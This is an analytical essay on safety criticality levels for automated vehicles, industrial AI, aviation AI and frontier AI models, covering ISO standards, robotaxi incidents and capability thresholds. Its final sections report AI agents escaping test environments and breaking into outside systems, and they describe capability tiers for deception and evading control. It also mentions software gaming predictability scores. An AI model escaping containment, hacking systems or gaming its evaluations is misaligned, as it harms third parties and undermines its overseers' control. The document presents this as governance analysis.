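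Fixing controllability at its worst class is cautious because overestimating the driver can no longer make the level too low. But it also makes the scale less informative. A potentially fatal hazard gets D, C, B or A depending only on how often the situation arises, so a car with a complete second set of sensors, computers and brakes gets the same level as one that can only switch itself off.

This is defensible, because an ASIL sets a requirement before anyone has chosen the safety measures. A second braking computer is one way to meet that requirement, so planning to include one shouldn't lower the level. But the human driver's ability has always counted in setting the level, and it seems odd to ignore the ability of the machine that replaces the driver.

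Schildbach explains that all the software on one computer must meet the highest level of any program on it, unless engineers can show that the programs do not interfere with one another. Automated cars typically run many functions on central computers, where the absence of interference is hard to show, so a single function at ASIL D can mean that a lot of other software must meet ASIL D too.

The controllability class does not account for two other effects of removing the driver. ISO 26262 originally assumed that engineers could make a faulty function safe by switching it off. This works for cruise control, because the driver keeps driving, but a driverless car at motorway speed has to keep steering. Mohan (2018) points out in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* that drivers have also dealt with failures nobody anticipated. Engineers only grade the hazards they have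 identified, so even the worst controllability class doesn't make up for losing that help.

### Measuring the fallback

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposed making controllability informative again by splitting it into transferability (how well the vehicle can hand over to a fallback in time) and predictability (how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do). Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

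A successful transfer has to bring the vehicle to a safe condition before the fault can cause harm, and must not create new dangers on the way. The proposal has four classes:

| Class | Fallback | When it starts | Where the vehicle ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Full redundancy, with no interruption | Well before the deadline | Consistently in a place of minimal risk |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced functions | Before the deadline | On the shoulder or in another safe place |
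| T2 | Works only under some conditions | Before the deadline | Possibly just a controlled stop in its lane |
| T3 | None defined, or none achievable | Too late, or unknown | Undefined or unacceptable |

A class applies only to a stated type of fault under stated conditions. Engineers record where the vehicle stopped, how often it succeeded, and how long it took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe condition. They base the class on the lower confidence bound for the success rate, so a short run of successes is not enough for a high class. For example, if a truck succeeds in 300 out of 300 trials, the lower 95% confidence bound is about 99%. Raising that bound to 99.9% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

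The proposal also compares the fallback the designers claim with the one the vehicle can achieve in a particular place. Suppose a truck's designers claim class T1 because it can pull onto the shoulder if its main computer fails. Where roadworks block the shoulder, the truck can only brake to a stop in its lane, which is T2, so the gap is one class. The company must then qualify its claim, run more tests, or remove such stretches from the truck's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work.

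If the roadworks are just beyond a blind bend, stopping in the lane could cause a crash. The achievable class is then T3 and the gap is two, so the claim is invalid for that stretch unless the company changes the truck or stops driving it there. This comparison is the most useful part of the proposal, because a fallback in the design may not be available on a given road.

Predictability runs from P0 to P3 and combines four measurements:

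- how unusual the vehicle's motion is compared with a model of expected driving;
- whether its intention becomes clear before other people have to commit to a response;
- whether its signals match its movements;
- how often it brakes or swerves with no visible reason.

The worst of the four results determines the class. Engineers calculate a combined controllability class by taking the transferability number, adding one for P2 or two for P3, and capping the result at 3. A truck with an open shoulder (T1) and clear behaviour (P0) gets a 1. For a potentially fatal hazard in a common situation, this would bring the total back to 8, which is ASIL B, as with a human driver. Blocking the shoulder would raise the level to ASIL C. If the truck also signalled so late that its predictability fell to P2, the level would be ASIL D.

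Shinde and colleagues present the combined class as additional evidence that leaves the official controllability class in place, and they do not want companies to use it to lower an ASIL. They also forbid companies to count the same fallback both as a reason for a lower level and as the measure that meets it. Both restrictions are sensible, but they limit the proposal. If a good fallback cannot lower the level, the truck stays at ASIL D and the new classes only document how well it copes. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to lower the level, and the proposal sets no fixed thresholds.

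The paper defines these measures but reports no trial of them. It suggests deliberately causing faults to test transferability and studying human observers to test predictability, with separate thresholds for different vehicles, roads and types of observer. It offers its rule for combining the two classes only as an illustration, and the choice of rule can change the level. Under another rule the paper considers acceptable, which takes the worse of the two classes, the truck with the blocked shoulder and late signals would get ASIL C instead of D.

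They also warn developers not to train driving software on the predictability measurements and then present good scores as independent evidence. The software might learn to score well while still confusing the people around the vehicle.

### Danger when nothing has broken

A better controllability measure does not help with hazards outside ISO 26262, which covers only malfunctions. The companion standard, ISO 21448, adds functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in a system's design or capability that cause danger even though nothing has broken. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the shortfall may lie in the specification or in the technology, such as a sensor's limited performance. It becomes dangerous under particular "triggering conditions".

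In March 2018 an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), the car sensed her, but its software kept changing how it classified her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking system, and its own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. Engineers who looked only for broken parts would have missed the classification problem. Under ISO 21448, they would look for situations that the software handles badly, such as a pedestrian with a bicycle crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

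ISO 21448 therefore changes which causes engineers look for more than how critical the hazard is. It has no equivalent of ASILs for functional insufficiencies. Manufacturers instead set criteria for acceptable risk and gather evidence that the vehicle meets them.

In 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles* gives the specification's scope as malfunctions and insufficient performance of AI, and includes data quality, design measures, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument. Carmakers use it with the two older standards. It extends the development process of ISO 26262 by assigning AI-related safety requirements to an "AI system", which can contain several AI components.

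### Sorting AI by its role and technology

For industrial safety systems, the nearest equivalent is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition of it. The report gives an example of a scheme that sorts AI along two axes. One axis is the usage level, which describes what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
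|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system but unable to make such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, with no automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
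| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The other axis is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards cover only part of the work for class II, but engineers can identify methods for the rest. Nobody knows a suitable set of methods for class III. One component may contain technology of several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

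At usage levels A1 to C, class I technology can follow the existing standards, class II needs additional requirements, and no known method makes class III sufficiently safe. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while in use.

Neither axis measures how much harm a failure would do. Engineers still need a safety integrity level (SIL) for that, and they use the scheme to determine whether they have the methods to reach it. Keeping these questions separate helps because a potentially lethal function is no less critical when nobody knows how to check the network behind it.

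The usage level can be hard to determine, though. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps plant operators understand how hydrogen is spreading. A conventional emergency shutdown system works independently, so the designers put the AI at level D. But if operators trusted a reassuring prediction and waited while the gas built up, the shutdown system would have to act more often, and TR 5469 gives an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. If the AI is class III, it can be used at level D, but there is no known way to make it safe enough for level C. Whether it can be used therefore depends on whether the people classifying it consider how operators will react to its predictions.

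Ladkin objects that the report's description of AI does not fit every learned system. The report describes a trained model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses it to produce something like a prediction. In the early 2000s, however, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with adaptive control, intended to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. An adaptive controller sends commands to the actuators, and the learned part may change during flight. Ladkin concludes that the report's considerations do not automatically apply to such systems. His argument about the output is a little weak, because the report mentions predictions only as an example. But the report's scheme allows learning during use only at level D, so it does not accommodate a flight controller that keeps learning and affects safety.

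TR 5469 also contains no mandatory requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may still treat it as a guide to good practice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026. *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), from the safety consultancy Reynolds & Moore, still presented the specification as a draft in June, and the hydrogen researchers described it as under development in October. Plant engineers therefore have a scheme for sorting AI but not yet the finished requirements to go with it.

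### Aviation: how much is left to a person

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship with the human who uses it. An EASA paper describes the four levels in the agency's 2023 AI roadmap. At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into a decision. At level 1, it assists a person. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the trade publisher Halldale, reports that EASA divides this level into 1A, for general assistance, and 1B, for help with decisions. At level 2, people and AI work together. Level 3 is advanced automation, for which EASA has proposed guidance covering operations where the human is remote or absent.

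EASA's levels resemble the control categories in the US military standard, but they are not criticality levels because by themselves they do not take severity into account. Someone still has to work out what a wrong output would do to the aircraft. A level 1 assistant that suggests the wrong landing speed could contribute to a fatal accident, while a level 3 system that schedules cabin cleaning could do little harm.

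EASA is still developing the rules that would put this approach into practice. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first AI proposal. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the proposal covered AI-based assistance (level 1) and teaming between humans and AI (level 2), with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025). In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards these more specific requirements.

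EASA also has to fit its rules to the European Union's AI Act. Its terms of reference for the project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie it to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### A level does not prove that the measures work

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) proposes an "AI-SIL" that combines a function's SIL with the complexity of the AI's task. The AI-SIL would determine which development and checking methods engineers should use.

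Adler and Klaes (2022) had already argued against this kind of solution in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a paper from ExamAI, a German project on auditing AI. They considered adding tables of AI safety measures to the industrial standards, with stricter measures for each higher SIL. The levels would keep their meaning only if the AI measures at a given SIL were as effective as the conventional software measures at that SIL. But the standards do not state how effective the conventional measures are, because the failure probabilities attached to SILs cover only random hardware faults.

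Adler and Klaes also doubted that learned models could meet the numerical targets. They estimated that models for common classification tasks made mistakes between one time in ten and one time in 1,000, even after developers had taken many precautions. SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands, so even the best of these models erred ten times too often. The comparison is rough because not every mistake is dangerous; a car that misreads one camera image may correct itself on the next. Their figures also date from 2022, and better models may have lower error rates. Even so, nobody could tell from a lower error rate alone whether a particular list of measures had produced it.

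The main objection to extending the scales with new tables is that a committee can create an "AI SIL 3", list the measures it requires and certify every developer who carries them out, without any evidence that the measures make AI safe enough for SIL 3. TR 5469 leaves much of the choice of measures open, since its table calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" for class II technology without specifying the set. The objection applies less to transferability classes because they depend on measured success, but only for the faults and conditions that someone has tested.

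Conventional software has a similar gap, because nobody can directly show that following the SIL 4 process produces the required failure rate. But engineers have better grounds for trusting that process, because decades of use support it, including the aviation record, in which Bloomfield and Rushby found no modern accident caused by a failure to implement the requirements correctly. New measures for AI have no comparable history. Braband and Schäbe's proposal to give the AI an explicit share of the failure budget would at least set a target for these measures, but their calculation depends on knowing the distribution of the data.

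Adler and Klaes would use an assurance case for each system. Developers would first argue that conventional software could not reasonably replace the learned model and that they had reduced the consequences of its errors as far as practicable. They would then have to show that they had made critical errors as unlikely as practicable and that the remaining probability met a stated target. After deployment, they would monitor whether the assumptions behind the argument still held.

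Industry, insurance and standards experts discussed the proposal at a workshop and found practical problems. Different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, suppliers may not want to reveal how their products work, and few people know both safety engineering and data science. The proposed approach is also slower than a checklist and often more expensive.

The documents that followed moved towards both fixed rules and assurance arguments. TR 5469, which Adler and Klaes had seen heading towards fixed rules, offered a classification table, while ISO/PAS 8800 included evidence for an assurance argument in its scope. A criticality level could still determine how strong such an argument has to be, but auditors would need a consistent way to judge its strength. Adler and Klaes cite research that found no plausible justification for basing decisions about deploying critical systems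 on any existing technique for quantifying confidence.

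## The case for redefining what counts as critical

When a robotaxi encounters a situation it can't handle, it often stops where it is. Stopping protects its passengers, but the car may then block a fire engine. In 2023 San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt anyone, but they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies.

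In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) use such incidents to argue that the definitions the scales rely on are too narrow. Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen teaches law at the University of Miami. Their criticism is more basic than a dispute about how to score controllability, because engineers don't score anything that their standard doesn't count as a harm.

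### What the driver used to take care of

ISO 26262 counts only physical injury to people as harm. Carmakers usually take hazards one at a time, reduce the risk of each until it is no longer unreasonable, and then consider the vehicle safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks or to ask how unrelated hazards affect one another. ISO 21448 keeps the same definitions of risk and safety.

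Koopman and Widen think these definitions relied on a human driver to handle anything they didn't cover. Koopman and Widen identify four concerns that are now the responsibility of the vehicle and its makers.

One is the open world, where roads present a great many dangers that are each very rare. If there are 10,000 such dangers and each turns up once in 100 million miles, a car meets one every 10,000 miles on average. Fixing a hundred of them would prevent only 1% of these encounters. ISO 21448 assumes that developers can find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release. Koopman and Widen doubt this, so they want the definition of safety engineering to include finding and fixing gaps throughout the vehicle's life.

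Drivers also keep a vehicle within its limits. An assurance case traditionally covers a given use in a given environment, and a pilot or driver is expected to avoid conditions that are too severe. A driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left its operational design domain, and then respond safely. This is hard for a learned system. If its training data included too few people in yellow clothes, it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

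The car is also part of a wider social and technical system that its designers do not control. A driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead may take another route, while a robotaxi may carry on and get in the way. In one case, a concert reportedly overloaded the mobile network and stranded robotaxis on a street that had nothing to do with the event. Koopman and Widen accept that a vehicle company can't analyse every hazard of this kind, so they would give it rules instead, such as keeping its cars off a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

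The last concern is legal and ethical limits, which may conflict with reducing total harm. Tesla once programmed cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and recalled the feature. Koopman and Widen expect people would object to automating a traffic violation even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions. They also imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If pedestrians accounted for 20 of 100 deaths before, they would account for 40 of 50 afterwards. Many pedestrians would not consider this a large improvement, even though total risk would fall.

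### Old and new definitions

| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or loss | Physical injury to people | Any adverse outcome, including injury to people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the system, and costs to society |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm caused by a malfunction | No new definition, but hazard analysis must address every safety constraint |
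| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to those affected |
| Safety | Absence of unreasonable risk | "Acceptable", meaning that an assurance case shows the system meets all its safety constraints |
| Safety constraint | Not among the core terms | A limit on risk, or on another aspect of the system, that comes from the requirements of those affected |

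The old definitions require engineers to make risk small enough, while the new ones require them to satisfy a set of constraints, usually including a limit on total risk. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) compares the absence of unreasonable risk to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want food that is edible.

Including patterns of losses matters because a series of incidents can be serious even when each one looks minor. Eleven of the 74 San Francisco reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Each incident might get a low severity rating, but together they suggest that robotaxi companies were putting a disproportionate share of the risk on people who were already vulnerable.

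### A robotaxi in front of a fire engine

Suppose a robotaxi on a narrow street comes to a fallen branch that its software cannot classify. It brakes gently, turns on its hazard lights and alerts a remote operator. A fire engine then arrives behind it and waits six minutes for someone to move the car.

Under ISO 26262, the robotaxi has done what its designers intended. There is no malfunction, so there is no hazard and no ASIL.

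The result changes if a broken sensor caused the stop. Engineers could pair the fault with the situation "fire engine behind". They might score severity at 3 because someone in the burning building could die, exposure at 1 or 2 because the situation is rare, and controllability at 3 because the crew can't move the car. The total of 7 or 8 gives ASIL A or B. But that level would only lead the company to make the sensor more reliable, and would do nothing about the branch, which delays the fire engine just as long.

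ISO 21448 can cover the branch as a functional insufficiency if the team recognises that stopping may be dangerous. The team may well miss this, because stopping is also the standard response when an automated car gets into trouble. A January draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defined a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The robotaxi meets that definition even though the building is still burning.

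Under Koopman and Widen's definitions, the delay is a loss even if the crew arrives in time. The fire department is among those affected, so its requirements become constraints. For example, the car might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. The company would then need evidence that its cars can detect sirens and clear the road, and that its remote operators respond in time.

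This spares engineers a calculation they can hardly do. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks how a design team is supposed to assign a consequence to blocking a fire engine. The answer depends on which building is burning, who is inside and how long the delay lasts, none of which the team needs to know to follow a rule to clear the road.

Although the new definitions would add the blocked fire engine to the list of things to prevent, they do not determine how strong the evidence for the rule must be, such as whether it needs the rigour of ASIL A or ASIL D.

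### Adding people and organisations to the equation

Koopman and Widen mostly look outward from the vehicle to the city around it. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, look at the people and organisation using an AI system. The three engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology begin with a standard expression for risk:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here s is an accident scenario, f its likelihood and c its possible consequences, and the risk R is the full list of such triplets. They propose to add a variable for "socio-technical alignment", STA:

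R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA measures how well the AI, its operators and the organisation fit together. It ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, a value of 1 leaves it unchanged and a value above 1 increases it. Three partial scores determine STA. The technical score reflects how clearly the AI system or its developers explain its task and limits. The human score covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust in the system, and the organisational score covers training and safety culture. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1.

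Their example is a station that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. In the usual analysis, the additions reduce missed warnings and therefore risk. But they could increase risk if operators do not understand the monitor, or do not know which to trust when the monitor, the AI and their own experience disagree.

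That warning is useful, but nobody can yet measure STA. Flehmig and colleagues have not specified how to combine the three scores or how to weight them, and they leave developing measurable proxies to future work. They compared the two hydrogen designs without calculating STA for either, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not formally validate the variable.

The range of values is also lopsided. Suppose a plant needs a safety function to reduce a risk by a factor of 50, which falls within SIL 1. If engineers multiplied the initial risk by STA, the worst possible score would raise the required factor to 100, which is at the upper edge of SIL 1. A score of 0.1 would lower it to 5, and the plant would no longer need a SIL-rated function. Flehmig and colleagues do not propose using STA to set SILs, but if a company did so, it could gain far more from a favorable assessment of its safety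 culture than it would lose from an unfavorable one.

Multiplying by STA also risks counting poor training twice, because the probability that an operator ignores a warning should already reflect it. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the old expression can implicitly include factors such as training and culture, but argue that engineers may neglect them unless they have their own variable. STA is therefore more convincing as a reminder to examine these factors than as a multiplier.

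### If everything is a loss

Criticality levels are useful only if they separate systems that need expensive checks from those that do not. Almost any product can cause an adverse outcome for somebody, so a definition this broad could make nearly everything critical. Koopman and Widen's list of robotaxi safety problems includes attracting passengers away from public transport, which is much safer than driving. Cheap second-hand cars can also draw passengers away from public transport, but few people would call that a safety-critical failure.

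Koopman and Widen reply that some losses may get a very low severity. This has some support from other industries, since the US military standard already grades environmental and financial losses alongside injuries, and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also counts damage to property and the environment. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) suggests another way to separate losses, by distinguishing reversible ones, such as a minor traffic violation, from irreversible ones, such as an injury. A blocked fire engine is hard to classify this way, because the company can move the car but cannot undo what the fire did in the meantime.

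Severity categories help less with constraints, which a system either meets or breaks. A robotaxi may have to get out of the way of fire engines and also let passengers out only where stopping is legal. Nobody would demand equally strong evidence for both. Someone therefore has to rank the constraints by how bad it would be to break them, and that ranking is a criticality scale. Engineers would still need such a scale under Koopman and Widen's proposal, though what they put on it would change.

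### Who has to prevent the loss

Wider definitions may also make it less clear who is responsible. If a concert overloads the phone network and robotaxis block a street, the network operator, the city and the robotaxi company all contributed. Koopman and Widen's definition of loss deliberately leaves out blame, which is sensible for finding problems but doesn't establish who has to fix them.

Narrow definitions of criticality don't settle the question either. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, explained that state law did not require companies to send help when their vehicles caused an obstruction, so emergency crews could have to deal with it.

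Specific constraints can make the duty clearer. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV announced that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their fleets to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will also penalise a company whose vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. These rules give companies defined tasks without requiring them to predict every effect on the city.

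They also allow for some failure, which matters because no complex vehicle will be perfect. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that regulations based on an absolute idea of safety can leave developers unsure of their legal position or even keep automated vehicles off the road. A constraint that a robotaxi must never delay a fire engine would have this problem.

### Whether the old words can stretch

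Some existing standards already apply to harms other than injuries to people. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, includes damage to property and the environment and harm to animals. It also covers the vehicle's total risk and requires companies to keep monitoring safety after release. Even ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts, which can be read broadly.

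NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, has since applied an existing term to the fire-engine problem. In a July letter to developers, it called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448, and said such scenes are not rare "edge cases". This weakens the claim that engineers need new definitions to recognise the problem.

Koopman and Widen argue that companies seeking to comply cheaply will read a standard as narrowly as they can, so it should state what it means. UL 4600 gives the writer of an assurance case considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe, and still limits the case to a given environment. California's deployment rules have a similar gap. They require evidence that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that they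 do not define the phrase.

The timing supports Koopman and Widen. NHTSA sent its letter about three years after the San Francisco reports, and Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that the agency had not opened a safety investigation into the issue. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Existing recall law covered that behaviour, but a recall happens after the cars are on the road, and engineers have to assign a criticality level before then.

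## Judging AI by capability instead of use

Engineers who grade a robotaxi know what it will be used for. A general-purpose AI model may have no specific use when its developer finishes training it, but a year later it may have thousands. Lawmakers and AI companies have therefore begun to grade some models by what they can do, regardless of how they are used. Most AI rules still grade uses, as the engineering scales do.

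### Levels for uses

Germany's federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission in 2018 to recommend rules for data and algorithms. In 2019 the commission proposed grading all algorithmic systems, with or without AI, by their "system criticality", using a pyramid with five levels.

| Level | Potential for harm | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the quality rules that apply to any product |
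| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, transparency duties, checks after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use, such as a licence |
| 4 | Serious | Also closer oversight, possibly through a live connection to the regulator |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

Assessors would determine the level from the severity and likelihood of harm. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the harm to each person, the number of people affected and the harm to society, which can exceed the sum of the individual harms. Likelihood depends partly on how complex the decision is, whether anyone can reverse its effects, and how much of the decision the algorithm makes. A person may consult the algorithm's output, have little real choice but to follow it, or play no part in the decision. These distinctions resemble the control categories in the US military standard.

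Unlike the engineering scales, the pyramid sets no limit on how far the number of victims can raise a system's level, and it bans systems at the top level instead of requiring more rigour. But the commission left the scoring method to legislators. Without a scoring method, two competent assessors could rate the same system differently, one at level 2 and the other at level 3, and only the level 3 rating might mean the system needs a licence.

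The European Union's AI Act also grades uses. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. The next level is "high-risk" systems, which either are safety components of certain regulated products or have a listed use, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness. Their developers have the heaviest duties, which include managing risks, checking the training data, keeping logs and making human oversight possible. Systems with limited risk mainly have to be transparent, and the rest have no special rules.

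According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management. The Act does not divide the high-risk level further, so a tool that sorts job applications gets the same level as one that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first.

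### Levels for abilities

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model needs stricter safeguards, whatever its use. The AI Act sets one for general-purpose models, treating a model as posing "systemic risk" if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. Reaching that total would take about a month with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

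The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of models in this category must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Training computation is a crude measure, because an efficient model below the threshold may be more capable than a less efficient one above it. But a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

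AI companies have set more specific thresholds for frontier models, the most capable of their time. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a group that evaluates such models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomed the addition but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

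Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, the one in METR's comparison, calls for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company also publishes risk reports that present its arguments about how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm.

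OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it. In September 2026, OpenAI put a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

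A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties. It sorts abilities into three tiers:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers help like that in public sources, or material help with known methods | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Does complex tasks less well than experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
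| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks; reliably evades several kinds of detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes production without human help | Beats the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

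OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people with better tools may get the model to do more. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The FAA is similarly cautious about novel aircraft systems.

State laws in the US define how much harm developers must consider. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but lawmakers amended it to follow California's definition.

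These thresholds are much higher than the one or two deaths needed to count as catastrophic on the military and aviation scales. They are also incomplete as safety targets because, unlike the aviation class, they don't specify how often such an event may occur. An AI developer in California has to publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, but the definition doesn't determine whether a one-in-a-hundred chance per year would be acceptable.

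### Harm before there is a use

A use-based scale cannot grade an AI model until someone gives the model a use. Unlike an uninstalled brake controller, an unreleased model can affect the outside world, because companies train and test models as agents, which take actions on computers by themselves.

During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had been monitoring the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

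The OpenAI incident counts against judging by use, because a team that correctly applied the German pyramid, or the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, would have found no application to grade. It counts less against judging by capability, because OpenAI's mistake was in measuring the model's abilities. That mistake is still a serious problem for this approach, since the company knew the model better than any outside assessor could have.

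People who favour use-based levels can reasonably reply that testing is itself a use. A test environment has tools, network connections and supervisors, and anyone could list "agent reaches a system outside" as a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps would have required OpenAI to describe that environment and analyse its hazards, and it would have done well to do so. But the analysis would still need a measure of capability, because the severity of an escape depends on what the model can do once it is out.

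It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. In *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web (October 2026) wrote that the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption meant the law did not apply to the tests.

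The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory. The Commission could argue that a test takes place in real-world conditions once the agent enters a stranger's computer, but a research model may have no intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to leave the test environment. Like the list of high-risk uses, the exception is weak because it depends on intended purpose. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

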